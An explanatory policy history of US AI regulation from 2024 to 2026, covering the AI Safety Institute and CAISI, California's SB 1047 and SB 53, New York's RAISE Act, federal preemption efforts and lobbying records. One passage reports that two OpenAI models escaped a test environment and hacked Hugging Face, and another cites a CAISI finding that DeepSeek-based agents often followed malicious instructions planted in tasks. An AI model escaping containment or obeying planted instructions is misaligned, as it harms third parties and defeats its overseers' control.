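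Under this arrangement, the government did not have to choose between civilian and national security agencies. A developer could give its model to a civilian agency, and the institute could bring in people with security clearances when needed. In November, Commerce set up a taskforce chaired by the institute, with members from Defense, Energy, Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. The arrangement's weakness was that it relied on presidential instructions and voluntary agreements, so a new president could change it without asking Congress.

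The institute did test some models. It signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August, and by the end of the year, together with its British counterpart, it had published evaluations of a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and of OpenAI's o1.

### Rivals ask for the same law

In October 2024 more than 60 companies, universities and non-profit organisations, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a letter asking congressional leaders to write the institute into law before the end of the year. The letter's lead organisations were Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for safeguards on AI, and the Information Technology Industry Council, which represents large technology companies. In an earlier letter to Congress, cited in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity* (2025), advocacy groups supported NIST's request for AI funding.

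Companies and safety groups had spent much of that summer fighting over California's safety bill, SB 1047. They could agree on the institute because the proposed federal law would not have settled their main disagreement. Companies saw voluntary tests as a reasonable alternative to a licensing agency. They also gained a federal partner with technical knowledge, which could be useful when a state or foreign government proposed stricter rules. Safety groups saw the institute as a first step, because a future regulator would need tests and people who knew how to run them.

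The institute's existence also helped. In 2023 the companies had been comparing hypothetical agencies, and each could easily prefer one that suited its business. By autumn 2024 the realistic alternative to the institute was probably no federal testing unit. Google and IBM could accept the institute because it gave advice and did not issue licenses, and OpenAI and Anthropic were already working with it.

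In July the Senate Commerce Committee approved the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would have authorised the institute. In September the House Science Committee, which had complained about the institute nine months earlier, approved its own version. That bill would have set up a Center for AI Advancement and Reliability at NIST, without the word "safety" in its name. Both bills would have kept the work in the Commerce Department, and neither would have made testing compulsory.

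Neither bill became law. Supporters hoped to add the institute to a larger year-end bill, but the House and Senate had not agreed on a text and time was short. Donald Trump won the presidential election in November on a Republican platform that promised to repeal Biden's order, so Republicans had little reason to make Biden's institute permanent just before they took control of the White House and Congress.

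Senator Ted Cruz, who was about to become chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, was also suspicious of the people behind AI safety policy. In his earlier remarks, *AI Has Opportunity to Improve Lives, Spur Economic Growth*, he had urged Congress to "pause before we regulate" and enforce the laws it already had. In November 2024 he asked the attorney general to look into foreign influence on American AI policy, and questioned whether GovAI should have registered as a foreign agent. A voluntary testing unit was not heavy regulation, but opponents could reasonably suspect that it would lead to it, because many of the unit's supporters hoped it would.

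The coalition's breadth was less useful than it looked. Most of the companies liked the institute but did not need it enough to use much of their political influence on it, and they could keep signing voluntary agreements whether or not Congress acted. The safety groups cared more but had less influence with the incoming majority. A determined senator can delay a minor bill at the end of a session, and its supporters then need party leaders willing to spend time on it.

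Trump revoked Order 14110, which had created the institute, on his first day in office, 20 January 2025. The institute survived because NIST still had the general authority over AI measurement that Congress had given it in 2020. The institute got a new name in June 2025.

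## State governments or Washington, 2024 to 2026

While Congress was considering whether to make the AI Safety Institute permanent in 2024, California came close to creating its own regulator for frontier models. A California law can apply to most of the industry, because many leading developers have their headquarters there and all would be reluctant to give up such a large market. In February, Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, which eventually covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and keep it off the market if it posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe.

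### The regulator California dropped

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) originally would have created a Frontier Model Division. In spring 2024 the bill put the Division in the state's Department of Technology, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The version amended on 3 July placed it instead in the Government Operations Agency, under a five-member board. The Division would have reviewed developers' annual certifications, issued safety guidance and charged fees. It could not have fined anyone, but it would have advised the attorney general, who could sue.

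On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) asked a committee chair in the State Assembly to eliminate the Division. The company argued that the Division's mandate was "broad yet vague", that state agencies had no experience of developing frontier models, and that officials with a political agenda might harm start-ups as well as large developers. Anthropic wanted companies to publish safety plans without the state prescribing their contents. If a catastrophe followed, the quality of the plan would help determine whether the company was liable. Under this proposal, the main judgement about safety would have come from a court after any harm, rather than from an agency beforehand.

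Wiener amended the bill in mid-August.

| Version | Who would oversee developers | Main powers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 July | Frontier Model Division, under a five-member board | Review certifications, issue guidance, update which models the bill covers |
| Anthropic's request, 23 July | No Division; the Government Operations Agency | Raise the threshold so that the bill covers fewer models |
| Final bill, late August | The Government Operations Agency, with a nine-member board; the attorney general | The agency updates the threshold, issues guidance and makes binding rules for auditors; the attorney general receives reports and can sue |

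Anthropic got the Division removed, but the state kept more power than the company had wanted. The Division's three most important duties passed to the agency that would have housed it, according to the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* by Calvin, a lawyer at one of the bill's supporters. The duty concerning auditors became stronger, since the Division could only have given them guidance. The California Legislature's final text also required the board to approve the agency's regulations. The limit on civil penalties was probably the more valuable concession to developers, since the state could seek them only for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

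The evidence that Anthropic influenced this change is unusually good. The company made a specific written request, the change came three weeks later, and Wiener said he had accepted "a number of very reasonable amendments" from Anthropic, according to TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*. Other critics had also complained about the Division, so Anthropic's request may not have been decisive.

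On 21 August, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its costs. Anthropic thought the federal government might in theory be the best venue for addressing catastrophic risks, but doubted that Congress would act in time.

### OpenAI asks for Washington

OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener on the same day to oppose the bill, mainly because it thought California was the wrong venue. It wanted the federal government to handle the risks of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, through bodies such as the White House science office, the Commerce Department, the National Security Council and the defence and intelligence agencies. It thought states could deal with issues such as deepfakes and bias in hiring. Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California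 AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He exaggerated only slightly, since OpenAI objected to state officials enforcing the rules and said little about the rules themselves.

None of the bodies OpenAI named could stop a company from releasing a dangerous model, and its letter did not repeat Altman's 2023 request for an agency that could. The three federal bills it endorsed would have supported the AI Safety Institute, given researchers access to computing and other resources, and funded AI education. OpenAI had preferred federal regulation for some time, so it did not invent this position to defeat SB 1047. But by August 2024 it was asking California to defer to a federal government that had no comparable rules and no immediate prospect of any.

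Some members of Congress also wanted California to stay out. Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, told Wiener in a letter that she felt obliged to comment because she was the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, which had jurisdiction over AI (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). Some of this looks like an attempt to protect the committee's authority, but Lofgren also feared that companies would leave California or withhold models there.

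The bill passed the Assembly 49 to 15 and the Senate 29 to 9, according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* and *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, both from the senator's office. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Google and Meta had joined OpenAI in opposing it, while Anthropic and Elon Musk had given it cautious support, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024).

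Newsom (2024), in his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, gave OpenAI the veto it wanted but rejected its argument about venue. He objected that the bill judged models by their size and cost, even though a smaller model might be more dangerous. He disagreed with those who thought California had no role in national security risks from AI, and said a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. If his stated reasons were his real ones, he did not veto the bill because of OpenAI's argument for leaving the issue to Washington.

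### An emergency office and a financial regulator

Newsom asked a group of researchers to advise California on what to do instead. The California Governor's Office (2025) released their final report in June 2025, and it became the basis for another Wiener bill, SB 53. In August, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, asked Newsom to treat a developer as complying with California's rules if it had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) argued that federal testers could use sensitive information that no state could obtain.

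OpenAI had already announced that it would sign the European code, and it had an agreement with CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, so it could have met California's requirements without doing anything new. The European code had some substance because its signatories were also subject to the AI Act. CAISI's agreements were voluntary, which made the federal option much weaker.

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025 without the broad exemption OpenAI had requested. The law lets the state accept a federal system for reporting serious incidents, but only if the federal standards are at least roughly as strict. California had given up on a specialist regulator. Developers instead send incident reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which normally deals with wildfires and earthquakes, and the attorney general enforces the law. The emergency office is a natural place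 to report an accident, but it has no general power to write safety standards for models.

SB 53 requires companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million to publish their safety frameworks, and generally gives developers 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). These rules resemble Anthropic's July 2024 requests for public plans without prescribed contents and a reporting deadline of 15 days instead of 72 hours. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, but the researchers' report had also recommended transparency, so the rules cannot be credited to the company alone.

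New York's legislature passed a frontier AI bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on changes that brought it closer to California's law. The original bill would have required developers to report incidents to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division. The final agreement created an office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, to oversee large developers and publish annual reports. The department had experience supervising wealthy companies with complicated systems, and it already required financial firms to report many cyber incidents within 72 hours, the same deadline the act sets for AI developers. New York therefore got something closer to the specialist office that California had dropped, even though the two laws impose similar duties.

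OpenAI changed its approach to the states in August 2026. A month earlier, two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI asked California to make SB 53 stricter by requiring developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing. Willing (2026) reported in *OpenAI's Push on Regulation Could Change How CX Teams Buy and Govern AI* that the company supported "compatible" state laws as a possible basis for a national framework.

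Darren Kimura, who runs a company that makes AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the extra rules might be necessary but could also burden OpenAI's smaller competitors. The hack gave OpenAI a real safety reason to change its position, as well as a public relations one. The change also made tactical sense, because several attempts to stop states from regulating AI had failed by then and OpenAI had good reason to try to influence what the states decided.

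### Congress refuses to close the state venue

In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted 215 to 214 to pass President Trump's tax and spending bill, which included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state laws that regulated AI. The Senate's version tied a similar restriction to federal broadband money. Senator Ted Cruz, who led the effort, then negotiated a five-year version with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican worried about children and musicians, but she withdrew her support.

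On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because even Cruz voted for removal once he had lost. The vote still mattered a great deal, because the House text would probably have prevented California and New York from enforcing the laws they passed later that year.

Republican leaders tried again in the autumn to pass preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, by attaching it to the annual defence bill, but that failed too. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365 in an attempt to weaken state AI laws without waiting for Congress.

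The order used several venues at once. It directed the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court. It gave the Commerce Department until 11 March 2026 to identify "onerous" state laws. States with such laws risked losing some broadband money. The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard for AI, and the Federal Trade Commission was to explain how its ban on deceptive conduct might override certain state requirements.

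A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order. The law firm Baker Botts pointed out that creating the task force did not change any company's obligations, because Commerce first had to identify a law and refer it to the Justice Department. A court would then have to agree that the law was invalid.

The order also called for a legislative proposal, which the White House published as a framework in March 2026. The White House asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development, while leaving them some powers over matters such as child protection and their own use of AI, and opposed creating a new federal AI regulator. The proposal would therefore have closed the state venue for frontier models without opening a specialised federal one. A bipartisan House draft in June included some federal duties in exchange for a three-year bar on state laws aimed at model development,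 according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

### What the litigation task force has done

In January 2026, the Justice Department created a task force to challenge state AI regulations, with lawyers from several of its senior offices. The task force was to consult David Sacks, the venture capitalist who advised the White House on AI, and others, according to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*.

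The task force's lawyers had three main arguments. The first was that some state laws violate the First Amendment by forcing companies to express views. Manatt's *The Coming AI Preemption War* reports that the task force was considering this argument against both SB 53 and Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, and calls the task force's legal theories "fragile or untested". The lawyers could also argue that state laws unconstitutionally burden interstate commerce, but in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California pork law that mainly affected farmers in other states. The third argument, that existing federal regulations already displace state law, is hard to apply to frontier models because few such regulations exist.

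The first case concerned discrimination rather than frontier safety. Musk's company xAI sued Colorado over its AI law on 9 April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, the department argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by compelling discrimination based on race, sex and other characteristics. The department did not tell Axios whether the case was part of the task force's work (*Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026). Even a complete victory would have been little help against SB 53, which concerns catastrophic risk.

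A court order paused enforcement of the Colorado law, and on 2 May legislators introduced a replacement that dropped the bias audit and disclosure requirements, according to AI Law Wiki's *DOJ Complaint xAI Colorado May 2026* (2026). Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that the state had repealed the original law by July, although a new federal proposal still singled it out. The lawsuit put pressure on Colorado but cannot fully explain the state's retreat, because legislators had already postponed the law once and this was their third attempt to rewrite it.

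In August the Justice Department supported xAI again, this time against Minnesota's ban on technology that makes fake nude images of people. According to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026), the department filed a statement of interest, which lets the government give its opinion without joining a case.

In November the department announced a larger Super Intelligence Task Force, which would absorb the litigation unit and lead work on crimes involving AI. An internal memo dated 13 October ordered the merger (Stanciuc, 2026, *US Justice Department sets up AI task force*). In the unit's first ten months, the department had backed xAI in two disputes over state laws, neither of which concerned the safety of frontier models.

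### Money for and against preemption

Both sides also tried to change who would decide. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that wanted national AI rules in place of state ones, began in August 2025. Super PACs are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they do not coordinate their spending with candidates. The network's main backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and it said it had raised $125 million by the end of the year. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. His case showed other state legislators that they might also face well-funded opposition if they sponsored such a law.

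Meta had committed about $65 million to its own political committees by February 2026 and directed much of the effort at state elections. That spending would be useful whether or not Congress overrode state AI laws. If it did not, friendlier state legislators could keep new laws weak.

On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supported candidates who wanted AI safeguards and opposed preemption without strong federal rules. The group hoped to raise $50 million to $75 million in total. Even $75 million would have been well under half of the roughly $190 million that Leading the Future and Meta had announced.

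The industry's money did not produce preemption before the November 2026 elections. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) reports that Democrats won 256 House seats and 55 Senate seats, and that candidates from both parties campaigned on worries about AI. Committees on each side supported both Democrats and Republicans, so the change of party control does not by itself show which side's spending worked. WilmerHale expects a steep increase in state and federal AI bills.

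### Conflicting rules or no rules

The industry's main practical argument is that companies cannot sensibly follow dozens of different laws. OpenAI (2025) warned of a patchwork arising from 1,000 bills in state legislatures that year. Most state bills fail, and many have nothing to do with frontier models, so that number is less alarming than it sounds. The two main frontier laws differ mostly in ways that a large developer can manage. A company that reports every incident within 72 hours, or 24 hours in an emergency, can usually meet both states' deadlines. Compliance would be much harder if one state required something that another prohibited, or if several states required their own tests before release.

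The national security argument is stronger when it concerns testing. California has no nuclear weapons scientists of its own, and having fifty states compete for the few people who can assess biological risks would be wasteful. But SB 53 does not require the state to test models, and a state office does not need access to classified information to receive an incident report or check that a company has published a plan. A separate, democratic objection to letting California set rules that affect everyone is that voters elsewhere cannot remove its legislators.

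Supporters of state laws reply that there is no equivalent federal rule to defer to. After the 2024 veto, Senator Scott Wiener said in a statement from his office that developers faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers". That was slightly overstated because Biden's reporting requirements were still in force, but Trump revoked them four months later. In September 2026 Attorney General Todd Blanche, whose department was opposing state laws in court, also rejected new AI laws (Charles 2026, *Attorney General Todd Blanche Rejects New AI Laws*). The case for a single national standard is good in principle, but it gives states little reason to repeal their laws before one exists.

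### Where safety groups went next

Congress's failure to authorise the AI Safety Institute at the end of 2024 made the states more attractive to safety groups. Encode, which campaigns for AI safeguards, co-sponsored SB 53 in 2025 with Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project. Encode had already supported SB 1047, so it was putting more effort into a familiar venue. Safety groups also had to return to Congress to protect the states' authority. They had powerful allies, including 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors who opposed the moratorium.

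In November 2026 four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI, seeking a freeze on frontier AI development because of the risks of cyberattacks and catastrophe (Nagle, 2026, *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development*). A judge could grant a freeze without a new AI agency, but the nonprofits would first have to show that existing law entitled them to a freeze.

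## Submissions, lobbying records and the Energy Department alternative, 2025

The AI Safety Institute outlasted the executive order that created it, but in early 2025 its future was uncertain. That February, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". Meanwhile, the White House science office asked the public what to put in a new AI Action Plan and received more than 10,000 replies. The longer replies show which agencies the companies and advocacy groups wanted to handle AI under an administration that disliked the word "safety".

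Most of the companies also avoided the word "safety". The Platformer newsletter column *America crafts an AI action plan* reported one use each in OpenAI's and Google's submissions and none in Meta's. That count is too low for OpenAI, which used the word at least three times, though once was in the institute's name and twice was about standards and regulation abroad.

### What the companies wanted

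In OpenAI's submission, Lehane (2025) proposed that AI companies voluntarily keep the federal government informed about their models' risks and capabilities. In return, they would get classified threat intelligence, an easier route to government contracts and protection from state laws on frontier model security, such as California's vetoed SB 1047. The Commerce Department would run this "front door" to the government, perhaps by "reimagining" the institute.

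Two years after Sam Altman asked for an agency that could take away a developer's licence, OpenAI wanted a partner without that power, and it made relief from state law part of the deal. This is a clear case of venue shopping, because OpenAI named the venue it preferred, those it wanted to avoid and the kind of law it hoped to escape. But OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that only Congress could override state laws, so Commerce could not have delivered one of the most valuable parts of the deal.

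Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) also favoured voluntary evaluations led by Commerce and NIST, and federal preemption of state laws on frontier models. Google wanted other countries to accept tests that a developer had done with its home government, so that a company could "test once, run everywhere". It also recommended aligning policy with ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard that the European Commission found unsuitable for the AI Act. A voluntary venue in Washington could therefore have helped Google avoid stricter venues both abroad and in the states.

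Anthropic (2025) asked the administration to keep the institute in Commerce and have NIST develop national security tests in consultation with the intelligence agencies and the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security. Unlike OpenAI and Google, it thought the government should require developers to test their models if there was evidence of critical national security risks. One of its examples was R1, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek had released in January. Anthropic found that R1 answered most questions about making biological weapons, even when the questioner was obviously malicious, though it did not think the model was dangerous in itself.

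Platformer compared Anthropic's security language to peanut butter around a dog's pill. The comparison fairly describes the wording, but Anthropic had also asked for a stronger NIST in 2023, when the president was happy to talk about safety. Anthropic kept asking for the same agency while changing its reasons, so it probably does think NIST is good at the job.

Meta mainly wanted to keep its Llama models free to download. It argued that export controls on such models would let Chinese companies set the standard. It also asked Trump to declare by executive order that training AI on copyrighted material is fair use, a legal exception that allows some copying without permission. Authors were suing Meta over such training at the time. A president cannot decide a copyright case, but Meta was seeking support from a friendlier venue than the courts.

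Some companies preferred regulators they already knew. According to PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want*, JPMorgan Chase wanted financial regulators to lead oversight of AI in banking. Mistral, a French developer much smaller than its American competitors, supported antitrust enforcement by the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission.

### What the advocacy groups wanted

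Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) asked the White House to "empower" the institute to protect national security and send its findings to the National Security Council. It also wanted the NSA, the FBI and CISA to help developers guard their models against theft. Intelligence agencies would offer to stage practice break-ins at AI companies, which could decline unless they wanted defence contracts or other sensitive government work.

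In its *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025), the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, wanted an AI centre in NIST and was willing to get it by "restructuring, re-housing, or replacing" the existing AI Safety Institute. The Center for Data Innovation (2025), another think tank, wanted the AI Safety Institute to develop ways of evaluating models after their release and to set up national databases of AI incidents. The top request in the Center for AI Policy's *Response to OSTP RFI* (2025) was for outside "national security audits" of advanced AI, which sound much like the safety audits others had been proposing for years.

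The Future of Life Institute's *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan* (2025) asked for compulsory off-switches on all advanced AI and a moratorium on systems that might escape human control. It presented these measures as a way to keep the presidency from losing power to an AI or a rival authority, an argument evidently aimed at the president.

The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), a civil liberties group, wanted NIST to keep writing voluntary standards, and wanted those standards to cover not only weapons risks but also privacy, discrimination and products that do not work. It did not present its concerns as security issues. To support its request, it cited orders from Trump's first term that had promised to protect privacy and civil liberties.

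| Respondent | Body named | Task | Main image of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Commerce | Voluntary testing; single contact for companies | Competition with China |
| Google | Commerce and NIST | Voluntary tests that other countries would accept | An industry in global competition |
| Anthropic | Commerce and NIST | National security tests | Security |
| | Energy or ODNI | Study of security for models that act with little supervision | Security |
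| Meta | White House | Executive order on copyright | Competition with China |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | AI Safety Institute | Tests for biological and cyber risks | Security |
| | NSA, FBI and CISA | Protection of AI companies from theft | Security |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | NIST | Evaluation and standards | Security and public trust |
| | Energy's laboratories | Research on secure and reliable AI | Security and public trust |
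| Center for AI Policy | Outside auditors, for the benefit of security agencies | Audits of advanced AI | Security and loss of control |
| Center for Democracy & Technology | NIST | Voluntary standards | Harm to consumers and citizens |
| Future of Life Institute | White House | Moratorium and off-switches | Loss of control |

For *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), the Institute for Progress, a think tank, used AI to extract 4,784 recommendations from the 721 submissions most likely to contain serious policy ideas. The Commerce Department had the largest share of recommendations of any department or agency, about 12%, compared with 10% for the Executive Office of the President, 7% for the National Science Foundation and 6% for the Defense Department. NIST was the most popular individual office, with 6%, or 8% including the AI Safety Institute.

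Commerce was therefore the most popular choice, but not by much. In the count, a request to fund a training scheme also has the same weight as a request to test models for weapons risks. There was more agreement on which agency should do the testing. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic disagreed about whether testing should ever be compulsory, but all three were content for Commerce to do it.

### From AISI to CAISI

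On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". A House Science Committee hearing document (2026) describes the change as also restructuring the institute's responsibilities. CAISI would be the industry's main government contact for testing and research.

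Lutnick also told it to run unclassified evaluations of national security risks, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. It would compare American models with foreign ones, check the foreign ones for backdoors, and oppose foreign regulations that burdened American companies.

Much of this resembles OpenAI's "front door" proposal, in which Lehane had asked for a single point of contact under Commerce, voluntary testing, and checks on foreign models for backdoors. But Biden's 2024 memorandum had already made the institute the main point of contact for developers, and other respondents had asked for similar things. OpenAI didn't get the protection from state laws that it wanted in return.

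The White House published its Action Plan in July. Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025), a law firm's summary sorted by agency, shows how much of it fell to CAISI:

- evaluate frontier models for national security risks, with their developers and with agencies that have expertise in weapons and cybersecurity;
- assess foreign AI systems for security weaknesses and foreign influence;
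- check Chinese models for agreement with Communist Party talking points;
- collect and share information on important foreign AI projects;
- help write security standards for data centres and plans for responding to AI incidents.

The Energy Department's role in evaluation was to invest in sites for testing AI systems in realistic conditions. DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, got a programme to make AI easier to understand and control.

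The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* found that nearly two-fifths of the plan's recommendations involved Commerce. Jessica Ji, an analyst writing for the Emerging Technology Observatory, pointed out that CAISI was already trying to manage a long list of priorities. The plan gave CAISI a great deal of work but did not solve its trouble hiring. According to the Federation, new PhDs at AI companies often earn twice the pay cap for most government workers, and senior researchers earn at least five times the cap.

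### Whether "security" saved the institute

Advocates who had switched from safety to security could reasonably feel that the switch had worked. The testers kept their jobs and their place in the Commerce Department, and the White House gave them more work. Anthropic said in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* that many of the plan's recommendations reflected its own submission.

But the administration had its own reasons to keep the unit. DeepSeek's success had made officials want to know how good Chinese models were, and Commerce already employed people who could find out. Closing the unit would have saved very little money. The submissions probably made the unit easier to keep, but there is no good evidence that it would have closed without them.

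CAISI continued testing for cyberattacks and biological weapons, which had been central to the institute's work under Biden. The change of language therefore mattered less to people worried mainly about catastrophe than the new name suggests. The biggest addition was the comparison with China. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of the performance and security of DeepSeek's models, and of how often they repeated Chinese government narratives. It found that software agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, 12 times more likely than agents using leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks.

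Groups concerned with harm to individuals lost out. In its *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its risk framework. It also told the Federal Trade Commission to review investigations begun under Biden, in case they burdened AI innovation. The Center for Democracy & Technology had wanted NIST to treat discrimination and weapons as parts of the same job, but got only the work on weapons.

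In 2026 NIST announced that it had renegotiated CAISI's earlier agreements with developers to reflect Lutnick's directions and the Action Plan.

Recasting safety as security also weakened the longer-term case for keeping the work in Commerce. NIST is an obvious choice to measure whether a product is reliable, but if the main question is whether a model can help someone build a weapon, the agencies that know most about weapons are at least as good a choice. Two senators soon acted on that reasoning.

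### The Hawley and Blumenthal bill

On 29 September 2025, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would create an evaluation programme in the Energy Department rather than the independent licensing body they had wanted in 2023. The programme would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, the same threshold Biden had used for his reporting rule.

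A developer would have to join the programme and, on request, hand over information about a model, which could include its code, training data and weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). The Energy Department would arrange tests, some of them classified, for dangers such as loss of control and use by hostile states. Anyone who released a covered model without complying would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

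The bill did not require a model to pass, so a developer that co-operated fully could apparently release one with alarming results unless another law prevented it. But the Energy Department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within a year, and it would develop options for dealing with superintelligence, which could include nationalisation. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The bill was much stricter than CAISI's voluntary agreements but weaker than a licensing system.

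### The case for Energy

The Energy Department's best qualification for handling AI is its experience with nuclear weapons. Its laboratories design and maintain them, and some of its staff have the clearances and knowledge to judge whether a model's answer would help somebody build one. A company cannot easily judge this alone, because much of the information needed is secret. Anthropic had been working with the department's nuclear security agency to test models for this risk since 2024.

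The Energy Department may also find it easier to hire. Contractors run most of its laboratories, so ordinary civil service pay rules don't apply to their researchers. The Federation of American Scientists thinks such laboratories can recruit from the same pool as industry. It wanted Commerce to sponsor a new one, starting with a version that might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. Commerce now has only one such laboratory, which is among the smallest in the country.

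The Energy Department's supercomputers are a fairly weak argument for having it test AI. Its laboratories had the three fastest machines on the main public ranking in 2025, but testers do not have to train a frontier model. The Federation estimates that evaluation would need millions of dollars' worth of computing a year, which Commerce could rent. It also points out that laboratories such as Los Alamos and Lawrence Berkeley mostly use AI for scientific discovery, which takes different skills from finding out how a commercial chatbot might fail.

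### The promoter as examiner

The main objection to Energy is that it promotes AI. In July 2025 it chose four of its own sites for private AI data centres and power projects, according to the lobbying firm BGR Group. On 24 November, Trump signed an order launching the Genesis Mission, which put Energy in charge of combining government supercomputers, scientific data and AI models into a single research platform. The department aimed to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. In December it announced agreements with 24 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

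The Hawley and Blumenthal bill would have required the Energy Department to test the products of companies that it also relied on as partners and might have as tenants. An official who had promised the president a scientific revolution by a certain date would not welcome a test result that delayed one of the models involved.

In 1977 the Energy Department absorbed the agency that had inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's research and weapons work. This made the senators' proposal awkward, because it would give a regulatory job to the successor of the part of the commission that had promoted atomic energy.

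Commerce has a similar conflict, because it is in charge of selling American AI abroad and Lutnick told CAISI to defend American companies against foreign regulation. Moving the tests from Commerce to Energy would not have made them independent. The bill's compulsory powers would have mattered more than the change of department, and Congress could have given those powers to Commerce.

The submissions suggest that few respondents wanted the Energy Department to be the main tester. Anthropic suggested it for a study, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy suggested it for research centres, and Google suggested partnerships with the department's laboratories. IFP did not list it among the most popular departments. Congress did not vote on the bill in 2025, but the idea of moving frontier testing out of Commerce came up again the following year.

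### What lobbying reports record

Federal lobbying reports give a partial view of whom an organisation approaches in private, beyond what it is willing to say in a public submission. Registered lobbyists must disclose their client, the federal bodies they contacted, the subjects and bills they worked on, and their total income or spending, rounded to the nearest $10,000.

Lobbying filers do not have to name the officials they met, disclose which side they took, or break down their spending by agency. A company that reports spending $800,000 and lists the Senate, Commerce and Energy may have spent almost all of it on the Senate and made one telephone call to Energy.

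The law also leaves out many of the conversations that matter most to a testing agency. In the executive branch, it covers contacts with White House staff, senior officials and political appointees, but generally not with career employees. A company could talk to CAISI's scientists every week without having to report it. Written replies to a public request for comments don't count either, so the Action Plan submissions would not appear in lobbying reports.

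These gaps make it hard to compare AI companies with safety groups. Many safety groups are charities, and the law lets some charities use a tax definition of lobbying that covers attempts to influence legislation but not most other dealings with agencies. If a charity and a company both pressed Commerce to change its testing policy, only the company might have to list the department. Large companies also tend to employ both their own lobbyists and outside firms, each of which files separately, so counting reports would overstate the number of organisations involved.

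Even an accurate count by agency would not show which venue a company preferred, because a company may contact Commerce to have CAISI test its models or to seek fewer restrictions on chip exports. IFP's count of recommendations is a better guide to preferences, since each recommendation is at least a request for something.

A lobbying report from the last quarter of 2025 that listed the Energy Department could have been about safety tests, electricity or a research partnership. Hawley and Blumenthal had just introduced their bill. In October OpenAI (2025) publicly welcomed the department's efforts to speed up energy projects for AI, and the Genesis Mission followed in November.

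## Commerce against the intelligence agencies, April to June 2026

At the start of April 2026, Congress had not acted on the proposal to move frontier testing to the Energy Department, and CAISI was still the government's main tester of new models. On 2 June, President Trump signed an order directing the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to design a new system for assessing new models. The order did not mention CAISI. Most of the argument between those dates took place inside the administration, so the record depends heavily on leaked drafts and unnamed officials.

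### Mythos and the banks

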